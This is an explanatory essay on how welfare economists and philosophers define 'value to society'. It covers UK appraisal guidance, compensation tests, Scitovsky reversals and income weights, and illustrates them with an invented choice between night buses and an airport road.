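# Defining "value to society": how a vague welfare goal can be made precise enough to evaluate policy

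## What the phrase "value to society" leaves undecided

People use the phrase "value to society" to defend policies, jobs, public projects and laws by the good these do for a community at large, beyond the benefit to whoever pays for them or profits from them. "Social benefit", "the public interest" and "the general welfare" are used in much the same way, and "general Welfare" appears in the opening sentence of the US Constitution. Researchers in two academic fields have tried to make such claims testable. Welfare economists evaluate policies and distributions of goods as better or worse for the people who live with them. Social choice theorists study how to combine the preferences or well-being of many individuals into a single ranking for the group. Economists and philosophers in both fields have written explicit definitions, several of them short enough to fit on one line, but the best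 policy under one definition is not always the best under another.

Most people who use the phrase have no such definition in mind, which seldom matters in conversation unless someone disagrees.

### Seven things to settle first

Suppose someone claims that a nurse who moved from a hospital in Manila to one in Leeds has a job with value to society. If "society" means only the United Kingdom, the care given in Leeds is a gain. If it also includes the Philippines, the care that patients in Manila now go without has to be subtracted. And if the Leeds hospital would have hired someone just as good a week later, the nurse has added only about a week of care there, however many patients the nurse goes on to treat. Researchers have to decide whom to count and what would have happened otherwise before they can estimate the social value of a whole occupation.

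A new bypass raises other difficulties. It saves drivers ten minutes but brings noise to the people whose gardens it passes. An evaluator could ask drivers what they would pay for the ten minutes, or ask everyone how satisfied they are with their lives before and after the road is built, and the two methods may give different results. Ten minutes of a surgeon's time may or may not count for more than ten minutes of a cleaner's. The result also depends on the period chosen, since the first year brings only mud and noise, while the road may look very worthwhile over sixty years.

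A ban on online betting stops some people from doing what they want. The ban does them some harm if what is good for people is getting what they want, but if it is being satisfied with their lives, some of them may be better off two years later.

Spread over these cases are seven separate questions:

1. Who belongs to the society?
2. What counts as good for each of those people?
3. How does one measure it?
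4. How does one person's gain compare with another's?
5. How do all the gains and losses combine into one verdict?
6. Over what period do they count?
7. What would have happened otherwise? (Economists call the answer the counterfactual: the course of events without the policy, job or project.)

Comparing gains and combining them are easy to confuse. Two people can agree that a cleaner's gain is exactly as large as a surgeon's loss and still disagree about the overall result, because one adds up all the gains and losses and the other looks only at how the worst-off person fares. More generally, as long as any of the seven stays open, two careful people can accept every fact about the bypass and reach opposite conclusions about its value to society.

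### One government's answers

Officials who have to choose between projects must settle these questions. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, defines a proposal's "social value" as its value to UK residents. This excludes visitors and people who might move to the country later, though when a proposal is for foreign aid, its recipients count. Social value includes everything that affects residents' wellbeing, not just money.

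Officials start from market prices when they measure value. Where a good has no price, or a misleading one, they estimate its value from behaviour, such as how much extra buyers pay for a house near a park. Failing that, they can survey people about their willingness to pay, which is the most money a person would give up to get a change (or, for a loss, the money the person would need to accept it). Researchers can also look for statistical links between people's circumstances and how satisfied they say they are with their lives, without asking about money.

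When gains fall on richer and poorer groups, analysts may multiply each group's gain by a weight equal to the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, with that ratio raised to the power 1.3. A pound gained by a group on half the national median then counts as about £2.46. The analysts must show the unweighted result next to the weighted one, so a reader who rejects the exponent can still use the rest of the work. They then subtract total costs from total benefits.

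This sum depends a good deal on the period it covers and on when benefits arrive. An appraisal covers 60 years for a road and normally 10 for a regulation. The government discounts later benefits by 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and 3% a year for the next 45, a schedule that HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) examined. At those rates, £1,000 of benefit in year 60 counts as roughly £147 today. A health benefit of the same size, discounted at 1.5% a year, would count as roughly £409.

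Officials use "business as usual" as the counterfactual, in which firms, households and public bodies still pursue their own ends with the money they already have. Growth that an industry would have had without a subsidy is called "deadweight" and is not counted as a benefit of the subsidy.

Up to this point, two officials with the same data and assumptions should arrive at the same figure. The government then asks for a "balanced judgement" of value for money, for which there is no formula. Officials consider the figure alongside risks, how gains are spread between groups, and effects that nobody can price, such as those on national security. The earlier answers don't follow from the facts alone either. For example, a country that counted benefits to visitors would place a higher value on a road to an airport.

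### Operational definitions

An operational definition specifies what to observe and how to combine the observations, so that two people who apply it to the same facts reach the same answer. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist whose experiments reached pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, and it became unclear what "pressure" meant at those levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman concluded in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. Length measured with a ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are then strictly two concepts, and Bridgman would let them share a name only if they gave the same numbers wherever both methods could be used.

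Few people still defend operationalism as a theory of meaning, but a weaker form survives as ordinary research practice. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) describes how psychology students learn to study anger by measuring something like loudness of voice or blood pressure and letting that stand for anger. This can fail, since some people go quiet when they are furious. A definition can be operational and still not capture what it was meant to measure. If we defined a law's value to society as its number of pages, any two clerks would agree on the answer, but it would be useless for judging the law.

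Bridgman's rule about names is still a useful warning here. Asking people what they would pay and asking them how satisfied they are with their lives are different operations. Until someone has checked whether they measure the same thing, the results are best treated as two quantities with the same name, "value to society".

Munda (2013), in *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy*, borrows from the philosopher Peter Geach the point that "good", like "small", depends on the noun it describes. A small elephant is not a small animal, and a good basketball player need not be a good person. So when someone says that x is better than y, we should ask "a better *what*?" A road can be a better investment than a bus service but a worse way of getting night-shift workers home. Economists noticed this problem early. Munda quotes John Hicks, one of the founders of modern welfare economics,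 who wrote in 1939 of "social welfare in general (whatever that may be)".

### Vague, ambiguous, contested

People who complain that "value to society" is unclear may be making any of three complaints, and the remedies differ.

A vague term has borderline cases. "Bald" is the standard example, since some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. An ambiguous term, such as "bat", has several distinct meanings, each of which can be precise. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), which also distinguishes sentences that are clear but leave out a detail, such as "I am going to visit one of my sisters". A contested term is one whose users disagree about which standard it should express. For some people, "democracy" means above all the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, for others an equal chance for every citizen to reach political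 office, and for others continuous participation in public life.

That last example is from *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956), which introduced the term to philosophy. Gallie imagines a sport a little like skittles, with no points or referees, in which "the champions" are whichever side plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters think its way of playing is the right one. They understand the rival standard, reject it, and keep trying to win the others over. For Gallie, an essentially contested concept must express approval of an achievement. That achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently by importance, and it must be open to change in circumstances nobody can foresee. Each party must also know that others dispute its use of the word.

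"Value to society" meets all these conditions, and it is also vague and ambiguous. It is vague because no sharp line divides a benefit to society from a benefit to a few of its members. A footpath that twelve households use could count as either. It is ambiguous because "value" can mean what people would pay for a thing or how much better it makes their lives, and "society" can mean the residents of a state or everyone alive. People can still disagree after settling these questions. Two people may agree to use the phrase to mean the life satisfaction of UK residents over ten years, but disagree about whether a gain to a miserable person matters more than an equal gain to a contented one. Vagueness, ambiguity and essential contestedness often occur together, and Gallie remarks in a footnote that essentially contested concepts start out ambiguous and stay vague.

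It is more doubtful whether the phrase is "essentially contested" in Gallie's full sense. Gallie foresaw the objection that the teams may simply be playing different games, so that their quarrel over who is champion is a confusion about a word, and added two further conditions to answer it. First, all parties must trace their standard back to an original model whose authority they all accept, as very different political movements claim descent from the French Revolution. Second, it must be at least plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or improve on that model's achievement. It is hard to say what the common model for "value to society" would be. An economist who adds up willingness to pay and a campaigner who wants the poorest served first need not share one, and on Gallie's own terms part of their argument may be a confusion of two concepts. Overuse has also made the label less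 informative. Väyrynen notes in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* that writers have attached it to a massive range of terms. For most purposes, the more modest claim that users of the phrase disagree about the standard is enough.

A definition can remove vagueness by drawing a line and ambiguity by choosing one meaning. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, argues that neither method works on a contested concept, because the dispute is part of the concept. That seems right about the dispute but too pessimistic about definitions. If a transport ministry announces that "value" means summed willingness to pay, its critics can check its arithmetic. They can also say exactly which part of the standard they reject, which they could not do before.

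### Welfare and nothing else

Most of the definitions that economists have proposed assume welfarism, the view that the goodness of a social outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. A welfarist can care about clean rivers, free speech and equality before the law if they affect how somebody's life goes, and can also give priority to people who are badly off. But a welfarist cannot prefer one of two outcomes when every person fares equally well in both. For example, many people would call a society that runs a secret surveillance programme worse than an otherwise identical society without one, even if nobody ever discovers the programme and it changes nobody's life for better or worse. A strict welfarist has no grounds to agree, because the programme doesn't affect anyone's welfare.

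The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* divides the view that only welfare matters into two principles, both of which are needed to exclude everything else. The first is that two outcomes are equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them. A planner who accepts it cannot rank an outcome higher for its extra freedom if nobody cares about that freedom, but could still favour a disabled person because of the disability, whatever that person's level of welfare. The second is that the ranking of two outcomes may depend only on people's welfare levels in those two outcomes. This rules out the special treatment of the disabled person, but on its own would still let freedom count for its own sake.

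Welfarists can judge a change to be an improvement without comparing different people's welfare if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Such a change is called a Pareto improvement, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and hardly anyone objects to it. But most public policies hurt somebody, so this test leaves most of them unranked.

### Two projects

An example with invented figures shows how the choice between two policies can depend on the definition of value to society. A city region has three equally large groups of residents and enough money for one of two transport projects, a network of night buses or a road to the airport, which cost the same. Each group's income and life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, are what they would be if the region built neither. A project's worth to a person is the most that person would pay for it. All the figures are for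 the same year, so the comparison doesn't depend on timing.

| | Low-income group | Middle-income group | High-income group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | £10,000 | £30,000 | £90,000 |
| Life satisfaction | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Night buses: worth per person | £200 | £100 | £0 |
| Night buses: added life satisfaction | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Airport road: worth per person | £0 | £150 | £450 |
| Airport road: added life satisfaction | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

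The set-up answers three of the seven questions: who belongs to the society, over what period the effects count, and what would happen otherwise. It offers two competing measures of what is good for people, and leaves open how to compare different groups' gains and how to combine them.

Leaving aside what else the money could buy, either project is a Pareto improvement on building nothing, because two groups gain and none loses. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, because low-income residents do better with the buses and high-income residents do better with the road. A low-income resident would give up £200 for the buses, which is 2% of a year's income, while a high-income resident would give up £450 for the road, which is 0.5%. The phrase "value to society" doesn't settle which project is better.

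## Can a society have a good of its own?

Some critics think that no definition could settle the choice between the buses and the road, because "value to society" is an empty phrase and not just an imprecise one. Their argument is short:

1. Only individuals have wants, or lives that go well or badly.
2. What is good for one person is not thereby good for anyone else.
3. So when a policy helps some people at the expense of others, there is no further person or thing for which the total is good.

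Once we know what each project does for each resident, we know everything about whom it is good for, because the region does not benefit separately from its residents.

That is hard to deny, although some people believe that a nation or a language can flourish in a way that goes beyond the flourishing of its members. But it doesn't show that the phrase is empty. To show that, the critics also need a premise they seldom state: that one outcome can be better overall only if the total is better for someone or something. The economists who first argued over the phrase mostly disagreed about whether a society can want anything, which is a different question.

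### The quarrel over "social value"

In *The "Social Value" Debate*, Fiorito (2024) reconstructs how the American economist John Bates Clark arrived in 1899 at a unit for measuring wealth. Clark starts with a Robinson Crusoe who works each day until another hour would be more of a burden than its product is worth. If someone takes the food Crusoe made in the morning, he makes more food and goes without the small luxury he would have made in the last hour. He loses only that luxury whichever hour's product is taken, so the burden of the last hour measures the value of what he makes in every hour. Clark applied the same reasoning to a whole society, which he had earlier called "one great isolated being". He thought the burden of its last hour of labour measured the value of everything it made, and that market prices agreed with this measure under free competition.

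Clark saw that some prices did not fit his account. A famous soprano could earn enough from one song to buy a wagon-load of goods made by people in desperate poverty. Clark attributed such cases to monopoly, and he treated differences in wealth as a kind of monopoly too.

Edwin Seligman, Clark's colleague, wrote in 1901 that an apple is worth twice as much as a nut because the community, "after comparing and averaging individual preferences", feels the lack of an apple twice as keenly. When he reused the passage in a textbook four years later, he still said that the community compares preferences, but he dropped the averaging and did not explain how else it does so.

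Joseph Schumpeter (1909), in *On the Concept of Social Value*, observed that the term "social value" was in nearly every textbook and that writers generally used it "without careful definition". Economists of the time explained value by starting from the wants that people feel, but society, "having no brain or nerves in a physical sense", feels none. The goods in a country also belong to individuals, who don't meet to find out what the community wants. He argued that this was true even if people are unselfish. They may want battleships purely for the sake of the community, but the wants are still those of individuals. He made an exception for a communist society, whose members would decide together what to produce. It could have wants of its own, though its members would have to settle them "somewhat artificially".

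Schumpeter's point about wealth is a stronger objection to Clark than the remark about nerves. Market prices would match the values of such a community only if people met to express their wants, gave everyone's wants equal weight regardless of wealth, and produced the same goods and shared them out on the same principle. Actual markets meet none of these conditions. The price of a good depends on the buyer who is only just willing to pay it, and we can't tell from the price whether that buyer is poor or doesn't much care for the good. In the transport example, high-income residents would pay more for the road than low-income residents would for the buses, but that doesn't show which group would miss its project more.

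Schumpeter thought the term "social value" mattered because of the optimism it encouraged. Clark and others held that under free competition, workers, landowners and investors each receive what their services are worth to the community. On that view, a competitive market works much like a "benevolent and intelligent ruler" and leaves people with only minor grievances. Schumpeter replied that people's pay depends on how useful the last unit of their work is, not on how useful all of it is together. Farmers keep everyone alive, for example, but when grain is plentiful one more sack is worth very little, and every sack sells at that price. So even if we accept the idea of social value, people receive less than their work is worth to the community, sometimes far less. Schumpeter concluded that the theory could not be used to justify competition.

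He still accepted the term as a handy way to refer to how people influence one another's wants, as in fashion, and sometimes as a useful "scientific fiction".

Schumpeter named the Austrian economist Friedrich von Wieser alongside Clark as a founder of the optimistic theory, which was unfair to Wieser. In *Natural Value* (1889), Wieser defined "natural value" as the value goods would have in a perfectly run communist state, free of error, fraud and private property. He called market value a "caricature" of natural value, because real prices depend on what people can afford as well as what they need, so luxuries count for too much and necessities for too little. Schumpeter made the same complaint about wealth twenty years later. Wieser used the imaginary community as a standard for judging real prices, and was not interested in whether it could exist.

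In *Social Value* (1911), Benjamin Anderson pointed out that need alone can determine value in Wieser's community only if everyone has the same purchasing power, which requires a law mandating equal shares and people willing to obey it. Yet Wieser thought the community's leaders deserved higher rewards, which would give them more purchasing power than everyone else. As Anderson put it, "natural" here meant "ethically ideal", so Wieser's standard included an unstated judgement about fair distribution.

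Anderson, a student of Seligman's, wanted to rescue social value but rejected every attempt to build it by adding or averaging individual satisfactions. He defined the social value of a good as its power to direct economic activity, which came from the desires, laws and morals of many people acting on one another. He answered the charge of optimism by insisting that the theory was neutral and applied equally to a just society and a corrupt one. In a corrupt society, idle heirs to stolen fortunes might give the services of pimps a higher social value than those of statesmen. This answers Schumpeter, but it makes the concept useless to a council choosing between the buses and the road, because it describes what a society puts its effort into rather than which option would be better.

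Everyone in this dispute could accept that a society is in some sense one thing. In *Is There a Social Mind?* (1922), the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry granted that a society is a whole, an individual and a system, but added that a row of books is too.

### A fictitious body and a rational group

More than a century earlier, Jeremy Bentham had defined a community's interest without assuming a social mind. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he called the community a "fictitious body" and said that its interest was the sum of its members' interests. Similarly, we say that the average household has 2.4 people. No such household exists, but the statement is still true or false because we know how to calculate the average from real households.

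We can, however, agree with Bentham that the community is a fiction without measuring value to society as a sum of individual welfare. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, points out that a total ignores how welfare is distributed. If a disability means that someone gets less enjoyment out of each pound, a government that maximised total enjoyment would give that person less money than others. Someone who finds this repugnant can use a different formula.

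The American economist James Buchanan suspected that his colleagues had revived the idea of a collective mind under another name. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow had asked whether any method of voting, or the market, could turn individuals' rankings into a "rational" ranking for society (a later section explains the resulting theorem). Buchanan objected in 1954 that calling a group rational or irrational attributes to it "an organic existence apart from that of its individual components". He also saw nothing wrong with a majority that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because such a cycle keeps every decision provisional and prevents any majority from getting its way permanently.

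Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, is scathing about this criticism, mostly with good reason. Arrow used "rational" to mean only that the choices form a consistent order: if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Such an order doesn't require a mind, as a football league table shows. Denis adds that Buchanan confused a ranking of today's options with a promise never to reconsider them. A council can rank the buses above the road this year and vote again next year when it knows more. Buchanan's worry about permanent majorities is a good reason to keep holding elections, but it doesn't count against ranking policies.

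Buchanan later conceded part of the point. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of the 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, he and Gordon Tullock accepted that one can set goals for a group and call its actions rational when they serve them. They thought this might be useful if the members widely shared both the goals and a way of settling conflicts between them. Residents who disagree about the buses and the road may have no such shared method. A council that ranks the projects is then applying a standard it has chosen and should not claim to have discovered what the region wants.

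### One person's loss and another's gain

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians, who judge policies by total welfare, treat a whole society as if it were one person. Someone who has a tooth filled today to avoid toothache next month gets both the pain and the benefit. But when utilitarians let a large enough gain to some people outweigh a loss to others, those who lose get nothing back. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Robert Nozick went further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He wrote that when a government sacrifices one person for others, it uses that person and benefits the others, and nothing more happens, which people hide when they speak of an overall social good.

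Anyone who ranks policies should admit that Nozick's description is accurate. If the region builds the road, a low-income resident who still has to walk home at 3 a.m. is not compensated by somebody else's quicker trip to the airport. But Rawls's objection concerns how to combine gains and losses, and leaves room for ranking. Rawls went on to rank social arrangements himself, largely by how well the worst-off group does under them once everyone has the same basic liberties. (He meant this for a society's main institutions, not for bus routes.)

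Nozick's objection is mainly about what a government may do to people. A resident could believe that seizing a few gardens for the road would do more good than harm overall, but that the council has no right to seize them. That position makes sense only if "more good than harm overall" has a meaning.

John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) is harder to answer. Taurek imagines a supply of a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. If the drug's owner has no special tie to any of them, Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance of survival. Each death would be a loss to the person who died, but nobody would suffer all five, so Taurek finds no one for whom the five deaths together would be a greater loss than a single death.

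Frances Kamm gave a reply in *Morality, Mortality* (1993) that involves no adding up. Suppose we can save either Ann alone or both Bob and Cara:

1. From an impartial point of view, losing Bob is exactly as bad as losing Ann.
2. Losing Bob and Cara is worse than losing only Bob, because it is worse for Cara and no better for anyone.
3. So losing Bob and Cara is worse than losing Ann.

Taurek could reject the first step by saying that neither loss is worse, but that they aren't exactly equal either. A student who can't decide between law and medicine may still be undecided after someone offers £100 towards the law degree, which would be odd if the two careers had been exactly equally good. In the same way, adding Cara to one side might not make the loss on that side worse than the other. This position is coherent, but few people would keep it if one person were on one side and a thousand on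 the other.

Kamm's argument, which combines impartiality with the Pareto test, also does not rank the transport projects. The buses would leave the three groups with life satisfaction of 5.05, 7.02 and 8, and the road would leave them with 5, 7.03 and 8.05. Regardless of which group is in which position, the lowest score is higher under the buses and the other two are higher under the road. The council would still need a rule for weighing the gain to the lowest position against the gains to the other two.

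### Better, but for whom?

The remaining objection is about the word "good". In *Good and Evil* (1956), Peter Geach concluded from his remark about "good" and "small", mentioned earlier, that "event" is too empty a noun to provide a standard for "good". Caesar's murder was bad for Caesar as a living creature, and we can ask whether it was a good or bad act by the killers, but Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good event.

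Philippa Foot applied a similar doubt to "good states of affairs" in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985). When two people at a racecourse have backed different horses, one can call the state of the race good and the other can call it bad without either being mistaken. Foot accepted that a benevolent person can speak of good outcomes, since benevolence aims at other people's good, but she rejected the idea of a best outcome that stands outside morality and determines what everyone ought to do. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Goodness and Advice* (2001) that nothing is just good, only good in some way, such as good for a person, good at a job or good to use in a recipe.

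If these three philosophers are right, a minister who says that a road has "value to society" but can't say by what standard has said very little. The minister could specify a way in which the road is better by calling it "a better use of the region's transport money, judged by how well residents' lives go, with each resident counting equally". A formula can then specify how to combine the effects on different residents. Accepting this comparison doesn't commit anyone to the view Foot criticizes, because a person can accept it and still think that the council should keep a promise to build the other project.

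John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) shows how such a standard can start from what is good for individuals. Broome treats general good as a comparison of which of two outcomes is better. Two outcomes that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, and an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one (a Pareto improvement) is better overall. When people's interests conflict, Broome argues for adding up individual good, using a version of a theorem by John Harsanyi that a later section explains.

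The critics' unstated premise, that a total can be better only if it is better for some single being, now looks much weaker. It is easy to confuse with the more plausible premise that an outcome can be better only if it is better for at least one person. Broome and any other welfarist accept the second premise, but it doesn't imply the first. General good depends entirely on what is good for individuals, and no additional being has to enjoy it.

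Anyone still suspicious of this has to decide what to do with the transport money. If the council refuses to compare the projects, it builds neither, which also affects residents. It could toss a coin, but if it has reasons for its choice, it is already ranking the options, even if it never writes the ranking down. The English economist J. A. Hobson similarly observed in *Work and Wealth* (1914) that public-spirited people already act on some idea of the general welfare, and that their ideas overlap a good deal. Economists make such rankings more formally with a social welfare function, a rule or formula that ranks social outcomes, usually based on the welfare of individuals. Despite Buchanan's objections, researchers routinely use these functions to study climate change, taxation and growth, according to a commentary on the economics website Econlib.

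"The buses have more value to society than the road" can therefore mean that the outcome with the buses ranks higher by a stated standard that starts from how each resident fares. People can check whether that is true, and they can reject the standard, without assuming that the region has a mind.

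## Adding up what people would pay

The standard governments use most often ranks policies by how much people would pay for them. An analyst adds up everyone's willingness to pay, counting losses as negative amounts, and takes the total as the policy's value to society. This is the core of cost-benefit analysis, which also subtracts the cost of carrying out the policy.

Three residents, one from each group in the transport example, would together pay £300 for the night buses (£200 + £100 + £0) and £600 for the airport road (£0 + £150 + £450). The projects cost the same, so by this definition the region should build the road.

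Wieser and Schumpeter had already complained that the amounts people would pay depend on wealth as well as need. Economists measured value in money anyway, largely because by the 1930s many of them no longer trusted direct comparisons of people's satisfaction.

### Robbins and the problem of comparison

Arthur Pigou, the leading welfare economist of the time, had argued that moving income from rich to poor people usually raises total satisfaction, because poor people spend it on more urgent wants. Lionel Robbins attacked that argument in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). If a woman chooses a loaf over a glass of wine, we learn that she prefers the loaf, but we can't learn from any of her choices whether she enjoys it more than her neighbour would. Robbins added that testing the two women's blood wouldn't measure their satisfaction either.

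Robbins thought comparisons of different people's happiness were ethical assumptions. He didn't want people to stop making them, but he thought economists should not present them as findings. In 1938 he illustrated this with a story about a British official who explained Bentham's ideas to a Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins sided with the official but could think of no experiment that would prove the Brahmin wrong.

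Roy Harrod, an Oxford economist, saw that this would stop economists from recommending almost any policy. When Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, bread became cheaper and landowners became poorer. An economist who can't compare those two effects can't recommend the repeal.

### The compensation test

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way to judge a policy without comparing people's satisfaction. Free trade in grain raised the country's total income, so the government could have taxed the people who gained, paid the landowners for their whole loss and still left everyone else better off. For Kaldor, whether the landowners should actually get the money was a political question. John Hicks took up the idea the same year. Under what economists now call the Kaldor-Hicks test, or compensation test, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still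 gain, whether or not they do.

Suppose the region planned to build the buses and now considers the road instead. The low-income resident loses £200, the middle-income resident gains £50 and the high-income resident gains £450. The road passes because the winners gain £500 and could pay the loser £200 and keep £300. If the region had planned the road and were considering the buses, the low-income resident would gain £200 and could not cover the others' £500 loss, so the buses would fail.

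Most of the trouble comes from the word "could". If the winners do pay, the change is an ordinary Pareto improvement and nobody needs a new test. If they don't, the low-income resident is £200 worse off and may not care that the winners could have paid. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, calls these payments "fictional redistributions". He also quotes John Chipman and James Moore, who wrote in 1978 that the attempt to make recommendations without value judgements "must be considered a failure".

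Some losses are also hard to put in money. Kaldor recognized, in a passage that Munda quotes, that workers who have to leave a trade they enjoy will need more than their old income to be as well off as before. Munda doubts that anyone would accept compensation for the destruction of Big Ben or the Sagrada Família. If one resident sincerely refuses any sum for the loss of a footpath, the compensation required is infinite and the project fails, however much everyone else would gain.

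### When each option beats the other

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found a logical flaw in the test. An example with two people and two goods, bread and wine, shows the flaw. Each pair of numbers below gives loaves first and bottles second.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| State B | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |

Both people like to have some of each good. Person 1 ranks (1, 1) above (2, 0), and (2, 0) above (1, 0). Person 2 ranks (1, 1) above (0, 2), and (0, 2) above (0, 1).

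1. Start in state A and move to B. Person 1 loses a loaf and person 2 gains a bottle. Person 2 could now give a bottle to person 1, who would have (1, 1), which is better than the (2, 0) of state A. Person 2 would have (0, 1), exactly as in A. So B passes the test against A.
2. Start in state B and move to A. Person 1 gains a loaf and person 2 loses a bottle. Person 1 could now give a loaf to person 2, who would have (1, 1), which is better than the (0, 2) of state B. Person 1 would have (1, 0), exactly as in B. So A passes the test against B.

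(If people can split loaves and bottles, the giver can hold back a little and gain as well.)

An adviser who relied on the test would recommend that a country in state A move to B, and then that it move back. This happens because the test compares what people actually have in the current state with the best they could have in the proposed one. Each state contains enough to give one person a mixture without hurting the other, but neither person has a mixture in the actual distribution, so the proposed state always looks better.

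Scitovsky's remedy was to require that a change pass the test and that the change back fail it. This amounts to combining two versions of the test, which *Scitovsky reversals and practical benefit-cost analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) distinguishes. Kaldor started from the situation after the change and asked whether the winners could compensate the losers. In his 1940 version, Hicks started from the situation before the change and asked whether the losers could pay the winners to give it up. In the example, the move to B passes Kaldor's test but fails Hicks's, so the double test ranks neither state above the other. This removes the contradiction, but the double test can rank B above A and C above B without ranking C above A, as the essay *Why the Kaldor-Hicks criterion can be non-transitive* explains.

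It is less clear how often reversals happen in practice. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe argue that they are unlikely in most applications. They also claimed that if production possibilities don't change, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they get richer, but they corrected this in an erratum, *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*. The transport projects are safe from reversals because the sums are small compared with incomes and a bus network hardly changes other prices. Reversals are more plausible with a trade agreement or a large tax reform.

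In 1974 Robin Boadway described a related problem, that total willingness to pay can be positive even when compensation is impossible. Suppose an island has fixed stocks of bread and wine, and its people have already made every trade that would help someone without hurting anyone else. The government then takes some goods from one person and gives them to another, and prices change as people trade again. No compensation could make the change a Pareto improvement on the original position, because the stocks are the same and the earlier trades had left no such improvement to make. Yet the measured gains will usually exceed the measured losses. At the new prices, each person could get back to the old level of satisfaction for less than the cost of the old basket, by buying more of whatever has become cheaper. Added together, these savings appear as a net gain, but the islanders can't all buy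 more of the cheaper good because its stock is fixed.

### Every sum has weights

Adding up pounds without adjusting them takes a position on distribution, because it gives every pound a weight of 1. That is neutral between people only if an extra pound does everyone the same amount of good. If it does three times as much good for someone on £10,000 as for someone on £30,000, then counting their pounds equally means counting the poorer person's welfare one third as much as the richer person's.

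Manski gives an example from research on policing. Richer people can pay more to avoid crime, so moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one would look cost-effective if benefits were measured by willingness to pay. The economists who reported this, Patricio Domínguez-Rivera and Steven Raphael, worried about it but defended the method, arguing that the winners could compensate the losers. Wolcher, in *Senseless Kindness*, objects more broadly that the method takes the existing legal distribution of property as given. Its recommendations are then only as legitimate as that distribution.

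The unweighted total is the right measure if the government has already distributed resources in the best possible way and can keep doing so with payments that don't change anyone's behaviour. An extra pound is then worth the same to society whoever receives it, so a larger total is always better. Paul Samuelson made this argument in 1956. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Individual well-being and social welfare*, sets it out but calls the two assumptions unrealistic and points out that the argument fails if either is dropped.

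Governments depart from equal weights when the result would be absurd. Fraud against the state moves money to a criminal without using anything up, so in a plain sum the loss and the gain cancel out. The UK government tells its officials to give the fraudster's gain a weight of zero and count only the loss, as if the money had left UK society.

A less drastic method is to use income weights like those in the UK government's manual, but with any exponent:

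weight = (reference income ÷ own income)^η

The exponent η (the Greek letter eta) sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. A later section explains where the formula comes from. When η is 0, every weight is 1 and we are back at the plain sum. When η is 1, a gain worth 1% of income counts equally for everyone. Changing the reference income multiplies all the weights by the same number, so it can't change which project comes first. With £30,000 as the reference and η at 1, the projects come out as follows:

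| | Weight | Night buses | Airport road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income resident | 3 | £600 | £0 |
| Middle-income resident | 1 | £100 | £150 |
| High-income resident | 1/3 | £0 | £150 |
| Weighted total | | £700 | £300 |

The buses now win by more than two to one, with no change in what anyone would pay.

Kaldor and Hicks wanted to separate the size of a gain from its distribution, and Fleurbaey gives a formula that does this for small changes. The weighted total equals the plain total multiplied by the average weight (here about 1.44), plus a correction that is positive when gains go mostly to people with high weights. For the road, size contributes £867 and the correction is −£567. For the buses, size contributes £433 and the correction is +£267. The two parts can be reported separately, but someone still has to choose weights to calculate the correction, which in this example puts the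 buses ahead of the road.

### Official weights in Britain and America

The UK government's exponent of 1.3 would put the buses further ahead, at about £934 to £258, if the region's middle income is also the national median. The government bases this exponent on a review of international evidence. It also tells analysts to adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children before applying the weights, since a single person lives better on £30,000 than a family of four does.

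Weighting remains optional. If redistribution is an aim of the proposal, or the distributional effects are very large, analysts should estimate the effects on each group's welfare. Sources disagree about how much changed in the February 2026 edition, which followed a review in 2025. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed firmer guidance to use weights where they are relevant, while London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* found no major new guidance on distributional analysis. The government isn't entirely consistent about the exponent. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets it at 1.0 for comparing people today with richer people in the future, although the evidence it cites runs from 1.0 to 1.5.

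A British transport ministry choosing between the buses and the road would probably not use weights. For the Department for Transport's *Distribution Incidence Research* (2026), the consultancy Systra and the Institute for Transport Studies at Leeds reviewed the department's plans to introduce them. They found that governments worldwide rarely use such weights in official work, and never in transport. They thought the case for weights was persuasive but saw serious practical obstacles. Only a handful of British transport models separate travellers by income, and those that do can take much longer to run. The available income data are also too coarse for the detail most models need.

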